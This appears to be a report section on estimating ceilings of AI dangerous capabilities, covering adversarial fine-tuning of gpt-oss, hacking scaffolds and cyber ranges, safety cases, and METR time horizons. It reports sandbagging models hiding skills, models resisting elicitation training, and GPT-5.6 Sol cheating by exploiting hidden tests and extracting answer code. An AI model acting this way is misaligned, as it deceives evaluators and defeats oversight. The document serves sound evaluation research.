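The main game included only two sandbagging models, both made from the same original. The method recovered the hidden skill in both, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%, so Taylor and colleagues offer no statistical guarantees. They also warn that a skill locked by a password may be easier to recover than one that a model conceals by reasoning about its situation. All the tests had clear correct answers, whereas for open-ended work such as research, writing a good example may be impossible.

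### The worst an adversary could make of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and train it further. A score for the released version is therefore of little use as a ceiling. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Nobody had planted a skill in the model, so the team could not compare its result with a known answer.

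The researchers assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good equipment for reinforcement learning, data on the dangerous subject and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not train a model of this level from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to simulate this adversary.

First, the researchers rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused them. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it biological questions from public and internal collections. In early experiments, it was furthest from expert level at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had o3, another OpenAI model, insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

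For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test, which also included five simulated computer networks that the model had to attack from start to finish.

The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" level of its safety policy. For biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it would be below that level too. The team also tested three existing open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see whether releasing gpt-oss would give adversaries anything they didn't already have.

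The table combines results from the paper with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which tested a slightly later version of the model.

| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 80% | Below | One point above |
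| Errors in published protocols | 54% | Below | Below |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below |

The expert scores can't all be compared directly. The 80% is the score of the experts' most common answers, and every model in the model card's test beat the 63% threshold for a strong individual expert. On the published protocols, no model reached the median expert's 42%. In four further tests by SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

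A test of the released version alone would have missed the capability in the first row. The released model scored about zero on those questions because it refused to answer them, but after fine-tuning it scored above the experts. On the protocols, the model remained below expert level even after training aimed at that weakness, which is the better evidence of a real gap.

Fine-tuning helped much less with hacking. The score on professional puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and the fine-tuned model was three points behind o3, according to the model card. Without hints, every model scored 0% on the simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but neither added more than four points.

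According to the paper, the original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing helped only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early, which the model's earlier training was already meant to correct.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests, concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in biology or hacking even after this training. Wallace and colleagues found that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities of open-weight models without substantially advancing them. They had not fine-tuned the competing models, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them.

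### How firm the estimate is

The experiment is a serious attempt to find a ceiling for a stated budget, but its scores are still lower bounds. OpenAI says in the model card that the hacking results are likely lower bounds, because better scaffolds or elicitation could raise them substantially. Wallace and colleagues add that they used simple scaffolds and a fairly small training set with no real-world examples of previously unknown software flaws.

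The number of attempts also matters. In the tests, a hacking puzzle counted as solved if one of 12 attempts succeeded. Wallace and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles with 367 attempts at each. They think a well-resourced group searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but that needing so many would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The ceiling for hacking is therefore higher for the group than for the attacker trying to stay unnoticed.

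An adversary might also resume the model's original training. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology data sets. Wallace and colleagues accept that training on the removed documents could restore knowledge that reinforcement learning cannot supply. They doubt that this would bring quick gains, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model whose biology data had not been reduced.

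Three outside reviewers examined the method before the release: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including by adding the training on faulty protocols and a new test with unpublished ones. It rejected a recommendation to let the model choose the best of several attempts in every test, because it expected little further gain.

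METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and labelled six urgent. It regards five of those six as implemented. Its remaining objection is that OpenAI has not published clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it set internal thresholds for biology before testing, but it did not share them or the reasons for them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from the High threshold.

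METR also considered only improvements that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not judge whether the release was a good idea. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, but it says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

METR points out that the assumed threat did not include one scenario. A biology company with more resources than the imagined adversary might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and release the new weights, which others could then train further. With open weights, the budgets of successive users can add up, so a ceiling estimated from one adversary's budget may be too low.

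Since the weights are public, anyone can test OpenAI's estimate by training gpt-oss further. More recent results from security training suggest the small gain in hacking may not be typical. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports that further training raised three models' scores on hacking tests by 6.7 to 13 percentage points. The tests and training differ from OpenAI's, so these figures do not show how far gpt-oss would improve.

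The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. Such tests cover only some of the changes that someone with the weights could make. The framework also lists others, such as editing a model's internal values or merging it with another model.

### When the model resists the training

All these tests assume that the model does not resist the training. This assumption is safer for supervised fine-tuning, where the tester supplies the answers, than for reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts. In 2026, Jang and colleagues showed that specially prepared models can keep a skill hidden through reinforcement learning meant to bring it out, although supervised fine-tuning quickly recovered it.

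This matters for gpt-oss because OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning. The experiment gives no sign that the model resisted. Its biology scores rose substantially, and its failures in hacking looked like general clumsiness. OpenAI had also avoided training the model's written reasoning to look acceptable, so any deliberate underperformance was more likely to show there. But Cedar's transcripts had also looked innocent, so an ordinary-looking failure does not prove that a model cooperated.

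A developer can check whether its fine-tuning recovers a skill known to be present. It could train a copy of the model to show a comparable skill only when given a password, then have a team that does not know the password fine-tune the copy as planned for the real test. If the skill does not return, a low score on the real test is poor evidence that the model lacks the skill being tested. If it does return, the result supports the method for skills hidden in this way, though a skill that became hidden during the model's original training might be harder to recover.

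## Hacking tests whose results rose with tools and computing budget

Fine-tuning barely raised gpt-oss's hacking scores. But evaluators can raise a model's hacking score a lot without changing its weights, by giving it better tools, more attempts or more computing time, and attackers can do the same. These effects are easier to study in hacking than in most fields because a program can check whether an attack worked.

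### Project Naptime

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes tests of whether a language model can exploit flaws in how programs handle memory. Meta's researchers reported that none of the models did very well and that models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model received a program's source code and had to reply with only the input that would trigger the flaw. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct an answer that was almost right.

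Glazunov and Brand's own scaffold, Project Naptime, gave the model space to reason and up to 16 steps per attempt. The model could browse the code, run short scripts and watch how the program behaved, and the software checked whether each attempt had succeeded. They also had the model start over several times, because they found it explored different ideas inefficiently within a single attempt.

The table gives average scores on the tests for buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes more data than the reserved space can hold. A full solution scores 1, and partial solutions earn some credit.

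| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Meta had reported 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo, the 5% that Barnett and Thiergart cite in their argument against upper bounds. With the original prompt, every success in Google's runs was partial, and Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.50 with further attempts. An evaluator who only repeated the test would have seen a convincing plateau at half the score the same model reached with Naptime.

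The weaker models gained much less from the scaffold, perhaps because they struggled to use several tools in sequence. Gemini 1.5 Flash also lacked a sentence telling it to find and exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one, its score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72, so the first Naptime result had not been its limit either.

A second group of tests asked the model to make a program crash. GPT-4 Turbo's score on these rose from 0.16 in Meta's paper to 0.76, but part of the rise came from an accidental weakness that made some of the programs far too easy to crash. Without that weakness, the score was 0.55. On the corrected tests, the original prompt with more reliable crash detection scored 0.26 on one attempt. Allowing twenty attempts raised the score to 0.32, as did using the scaffold with one attempt. Doing both raised it to 0.55. An evaluator who tried the two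 changes separately would have measured a gain of six points from each and could have missed most of the 29-point gain from combining them.

Glazunov and Brand thought that models still had to improve substantially before making a difference to their team's daily work, and they did not conclude that the models were dangerous. Each puzzle was certain to contain a flaw, whereas much of real security research is working out where to look.

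### The parts of a cyber inability argument

A low score is only one part of an argument that a model is safe to release. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the whole argument as it applies to hacking. It takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument that industries such as nuclear power and aviation use to justify an acceptable level of risk. The template divides a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly, and it lists "defeaters", objections that would invalidate a step.

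| Step | Claim | Evidence | Possible defeaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk | The steps below, plus monitoring for new kinds of attack | Harm may come faster than the developer can react, and commercial pressure discourages withdrawing a model |
| Risk models | The developer has found the easiest routes to serious harm, and the model opens none of them | Threat research and outside review | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
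| Proxy tasks | A model that fails these tests could not give the attacker meaningful help | Trials with people of known skill, and expert judgement | Developers may pick tests the model does badly on, and separate scores may miss how skills combine |
| Evaluation | The model stays below the threshold even at its best | Test results, fine-tuning and a documented search for better prompts and tools | Outsiders may have better methods or training data, and the model may sandbag |

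A risk model in this template names an attacker, a method and a target. Goemans and colleagues advise starting with the least demanding risk models, since an AI system that cannot help with an easy attack probably cannot help with a hard one. Nobody can write a test in advance for an entirely new kind of attack, so the developer has to rely on monitoring after release and a plan for revising the argument or taking the system offline.

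How much elicitation an evaluation needs depends on the attacker. Limited effort may be enough if the risk model assumes a novice. For a sophisticated attacker, evaluators should keep improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning until the gains shrink and, ideally, no known approach would predictably bring a large one.

An invented example shows how the steps depend on each other. A developer wants to offer a model called Lark through a website. In the developer's risk model, a novice uses Lark to break into a small water company's network with the skill of a trained apprentice. The proxy task is a set of 100 hacking puzzles. Novices with a search engine solve 10 of them, and apprentices solve 40. Lark solves 22 with a simple scaffold. The developer concludes that Lark cannot raise a novice to apprentice level, and releases it.

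Three months later, a programmer publishes a free scaffold that lets Lark solve 55 puzzles with its weights unchanged. The recorded score of 22 is still correct for the old scaffold, and the puzzles may be as suitable as before, but the claim that the developer's elicitation was adequate has failed. Without that claim, the low score no longer supports the claim about the novice, and the top claim loses one of its supports. The new score doesn't prove that a novice could break into the water company, since the puzzles may be easier than the real attack, but the developer can no longer use the old argument to rule it out.

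On the day of release, Lark's developer could reasonably have argued that a novice could never build such a scaffold, but a scaffold that anyone can download is within a novice's budget. The template allows for such changes by requiring a procedure for updating the argument.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Hacking puzzles mostly test one skill at a time, while a real intrusion may need dozens of steps in the right order. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that a model has to take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

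In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, averaged 22 and was the first to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

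Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the control systems, so AISI cautioned that the result did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

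The rise from three completions to six came with a change of model, so it does not show that better elicitation helped. With ten attempts each, the difference is not statistically significant by itself (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37), although the success on Cooling Tower supports AISI's view that the newer checkpoint was stronger. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Anthropic released the stronger version to the partners in Project Glasswing, its restricted-access programme. AISI's first results therefore understated the capability of the model those partners received. A developer that tests an early checkpoint has to repeat the tests on the version it releases, even if both have the same name.

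### More tokens for the same model

To measure the effect of computing budget, evaluators have to keep the model fixed and vary how many tokens it may use. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have recorded no completions, even by models that could finish with a larger budget.

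Larger token budgets also improve results on shorter tasks. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests run with the security company Irregular. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so even an attacker with little money could afford one. Evaluation is expensive because it requires many attempts at many tasks.

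AISI also expresses the results as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For the best models, the estimated horizon on hacking tasks was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The number of tokens needed grows roughly in line with the human time, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget than older ones did, so the same limit can understate their abilities by more.

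AISI still keeps the 2.5-million-token limit for its trend estimates, partly to compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so it has too few difficult tasks to show where the models would begin to fail.

A curve that stops rising looks like better evidence of a limit than a single score. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how steeply scores were still climbing at the largest budget, b, with

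g = (y(b) − y(b/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

where y is the score in percentage points. The result g is the gain that a tenfold increase in tokens would bring if the curve kept its slope. They treated anything below one point as a plateau. On a set of 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint at a high one.

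Sonnet 4.5's plateau is reasonable evidence that more tokens would not help it much in that scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues warn against concluding more than that from a flat curve, and one of their tests outside hacking shows why. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, raising the token limit from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points, but letting models submit revised answers raised the share above a fixed quality mark by about 14 points. The scoring credited the best submission, which a real user might not recognise, so part of that gain may be unavailable in practice, though this matters less for hacking.

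### A harder network in December 2026

AISI's next network, Zero Energy, had stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

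AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The models solved an easier problem than the designers intended, because a setup error let them reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of their reach at the start. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and AISI had the models' safeguards against hacking switched off. These conditions matter for any claim about real companies, but they don't weaken the point that the specialists' forecast, made while they were building the test, was too low.

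Because the three models differ, Zero Energy does not show how much a larger budget or a better scaffold would have helped any of them. AISI noted that better scaffolds, bigger budgets or a human guide could improve the results. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are therefore weak evidence of a ceiling, though they show a clear difference between the models under the test conditions.

### A protocol for elicitation

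Since results depend so heavily on the setup, evaluators need a systematic way to look for better setups. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that the institute's teams use. Researchers start by setting a baseline, choosing a method of analysis and running a small pilot study. They then improve the prompts and tools, while keeping answers from the final test out of the material they use for development. They look for and fix egregious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through prompting techniques that might help.

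Researchers also report the methods that brought no improvement. This saves colleagues from repeating them and shows how hard the researchers tried to raise a low final score.

AISI also adapts its experiments to different kinds of attacker, who vary in their knowledge of the subject, their skill with models and their access to computing. In terms of C(B), this means running the search separately for several budgets. The results can differ greatly between budgets. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

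AISI calls elicitation part science and part craft, and a checklist can standardise only some of it. AISI is working on a rule for when to stop adding compute. It wants to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether additional compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. No comparable check exists for scaffolds, because the next scaffold may work on a different principle.

### Lower bounds or safety margins

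Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that developers should stop presenting such results as upper limits on capability. Like Barnett and Thiergart, they regard an evaluation result as a lower bound, and they want developers to publish it that way and disclose the test conditions. They also want independent evaluators to have the resources to try methods the developer did not.

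The conditions should include what the scaffold contributed. The system that Riegler and colleagues built around a very small model (1.2 billion parameters) found all nine flaws they had planted in a test program. When they removed the handcrafted parts, the model could not trigger any of the flaws and pointed to the right line of code for only two. Most of the system's success had come from conventional security software. Riegler and colleagues had developed the system on that one program, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on other targets. The contrast still shows that a high score may be due mainly to the scaffold, in which case restricting access to the model would do little to stop an attacker.

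Goemans and colleagues accept that others may find better methods than the evaluators did, and propose to allow for this with conservative thresholds. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of T. With a safety margin of m points, the developer releases it only if S(e) + m is below T. The decision is sound if the elicitation gap is no larger than m, so the developer has to justify m.

For computing budgets, it can do so at least roughly. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate on its hacking tasks by about the same amount. In its example, a model goes from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, an attacker with 500 million tokens would gain roughly another 18 points. Each doubling costs twice as much as the last, which limits how many most attackers can afford. MIRI's *Inference Scaling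 and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also finds diminishing returns, with performance levelling off at some number of tokens in every period it examined. By its estimate, making up for a tenfold reduction in training compute takes about 25 times as much computing at run time. Falling prices will let attackers buy more tokens, but a developer can include that in the margin too.

Scaffolds are harder to allow for. Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer overflow tests by 69 points with a single attempt. Riegler and colleagues cite a comparison in which one model solved between 20% and 80% of a set of computer tasks, depending on its scaffold. If Lark's developer had required a margin of 60 points below the apprentices' score of 40, it could not have released Lark even at a score of zero. With a margin of 15 points, it would have released Lark at 22, and the new scaffold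 would then have raised Lark's score by twice that margin.

However, these large gains started from poor setups. CyberSecEval 2 did not even let a model write down its reasoning. A developer that already uses the best public scaffold probably has a smaller gap to cover, and it could estimate that gap by retesting its older models with today's scaffolds and comparing the scores with those at release. Outsiders can judge whether the resulting margin is plausible only if the developer publishes the test conditions, as Riegler and colleagues ask. The two proposals are therefore compatible, with the published score as a floor and the margin as an explicit assumption about how far above it the ceiling may be.

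How long the assumption must hold depends on how the model is released. Riegler and colleagues concede that uncertainty about what others may elicit is also the best argument for restricting access. A developer that keeps the weights can tighten access when a better scaffold uses up the margin. If it publishes the weights, the margin has to cover every later scaffold that people use with their copies.

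## METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

The time horizon measure that AISI uses for hacking comes from METR. METR's own software and machine learning tasks have also become too easy to measure the newest models. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model, and got three estimates ranging from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours. The estimates differ only in how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

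### How the time horizon works

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper proposing the measure, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people.

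METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' relevant experience to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. The professionals have no background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. METR then tries scaffolds and settings for the model on a small development set, and runs the model six times on each task in a separate test set.

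The last step fits a curve to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, it is a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls off each time the task length doubles. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%.

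METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, is 11.3 hours. With a slope of 0.7 per doubling of task length, a value chosen only for illustration, the curve gives 80% success on tasks of about 3 hours, about 6% at 181 hours (four and a half working weeks), and 1% at about 1,070 hours. The horizon is therefore not a ceiling, and a user who can tolerate many failures may get results on much longer tasks.

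The 6% is probably not spread evenly over the tasks, which affects how much repeated attempts would help. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 6% average could likewise mean that a model reliably solves a few very long tasks and never solves the others. A safety decision would then depend on whether the dangerous task was among those few, which cannot be determined from the horizon.

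### Three estimates from the same runs

METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, though it thinks prompts and task wording also influence how often a model cheats.

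METR normally counts such runs as failures. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it also calculated the horizon once excluding those runs and once counting them as successes. The table shows the results beside an invented example, in which a model attempts ten tasks once each. Every task takes a person 16 hours. The model solves four without cheating, cheats on five and fails one, and the slope is again 0.7.

| Cheating runs | METR's estimate (95% interval) | Passes in the example | Horizon in the example (95% interval) |
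|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 4 of 10 | 11 hours (2 to 45) |
| Left out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 4 of 5 | 63 hours (6 to 3,000) |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | 9 of 10 | 141 hours (20 to 6,000) |

The example shows that a few disputed runs can produce a spread this large. Raising the pass rate from 40% to 90% multiplies the horizon by 13 because the formula converts a change in the odds of success into doublings of the horizon. The effect is largest when the disputed runs are on long tasks, since those tasks determine where a strong model's curve crosses 50%.

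METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. A run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure may therefore make the estimate too low, which is the dangerous error when setting a ceiling. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill the task wasn't meant to test, much as memorised moves produced perfect scores at tic-tac-toe in the sandbagging game. That skill is still real, and a model that can find and exploit a hidden answer key may be able to do similar things in a company's software.

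Excluding the disputed runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The remaining runs are also not a random sample if the model tends to cheat on the tasks it finds hardest. It would be better to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, but this takes time, and a capable model may find new loopholes.

Even the standard rule works only if reviewers notice the cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. Any run in which cheating goes undetected counts as an honest success. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, and warned that a future model with a cleaner record might have learned to avoid detection.

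### Too few long tasks

Besides cheating, the intervals were wide because few of the long tasks had measured human times. METR's current task set, Time Horizon 1.1, included 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more when it was introduced in January 2026. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them, and the other times are estimates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, counts 228 tasks in the data, so about one in seven is this long.

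To put an upper limit on a horizon, a tester needs tasks that the model mostly fails. Suppose the model in the example honestly passed all ten of its 16-hour tasks. A model with a 100-hour horizon would do this about 23% of the time, and one with a longer horizon would do it more often. The ten passes would therefore rule out a short horizon but not one of a thousand years. One failure would make the upper limit finite but still very high, because the formula has to extrapolate from 16-hour tasks to tasks far longer than any in the set.

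METR's estimates were already very uncertain before GPT-5.6 Sol. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. Lee quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The two higher estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are far above that limit, and so is the upper end of the interval around the lowest estimate.

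In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to talk of a "broken" measure. He points out that models had exhausted the tasks only at 50% success, and that plenty of room remained at 80% or 95%. This is a fair point about reliability, which matters to a company that wants to replace an employee, but it doesn't help establish a ceiling. An attacker may be content with one success in 50 attempts, so a ceiling depends on the task length at which success becomes rare, and measuring that requires even longer tasks than measuring the 50% point.

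The human completion times add further uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 11.3 hours could become as short as 5 hours or as long as 26. The rate at which horizons double over successive models changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore much better evidence of a trend than of any one model's limit.

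Fithian also tested the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. It does over most of the range, but difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody can check whether difficulty also levels off for tasks longer than those in the set. If it does, a model that has just mastered the longest tasks in the set could soon handle much longer ones.

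### Why METR still ruled out automated AI research

Although METR had no usable time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, it concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible and was below the Critical threshold for AI Self-Improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. METR based these conclusions on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not significantly better than the best existing ones at software and research tasks.

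This is an argument by comparison, like the one OpenAI made when it compared gpt-oss with o3. It also assumes that the best existing models could not automate AI research. That was easy to defend in mid-2026, since companies were using those models every day and people still did much of the research. The claim that GPT-5.6 Sol was similar to those models is weaker, because the scores came from the developer and a single model can depart from a trend.

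The conclusion is more plausible than the measurement alone would make it, because fully automating AI research requires far more than a somewhat longer horizon on tidy software tasks. An error by a factor of two or three might therefore not matter, but an error by a factor of 24, the ratio of 270 to 11.3, is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two weeks later, claims that the model does not reach even the High threshold for AI Self-Improvement, the level below Critical. That claim goes beyond METR's stated conclusion.

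METR had access to the model's unedited reasoning and to both the final version and a "railfree" version. As with gpt-oss, it needed OpenAI's approval to publish and says that this changed none of its conclusions. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk based on private information, and advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Harder tasks and other measures

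In July 2026 METR proposed a measure with no top score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models, given up to $10,000 per run, had horizons between $0 and $3,300.

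A model cannot reach the top of this test by solving every task, because a faster program is always conceivable until it hits physical limits. Verifying the results still matters, because the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be random noise. The human cost is also very uncertain, and a single contest is a narrow basis for judging AI research as a whole.

In November, METR published a larger update that includes much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Relying on a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

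The update also includes tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Having experts judge the evaluation designs avoids one weakness of the older tasks, because there is no hidden answer for a model to extract, but experts are slow and may disagree.

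Data from inside companies point to shorter time horizons than benchmarks do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of real research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The equivalent figure for Google is about nine minutes. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

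Naam's comparison is good evidence that a benchmark horizon overstates what agents reliably do in everyday research, but it is weaker evidence about a ceiling. OpenAI's agents were doing ordinary work, and nobody was trying to get the best possible result from them on each task. Their success also fell only from 46% to 35% when the tasks doubled in length, a slope of about 0.46, which is flatter than the 0.7 in the example. A flat slope makes the 80% horizon short, but it also means that success falls slowly as tasks get much longer.

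Four METR researchers also spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying its AI research. They concluded in November that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Such a study can detect an effect on research that no set of test tasks would capture, but outsiders cannot check the estimate without the data behind it.

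## Release decisions that rested on ruling a capability out

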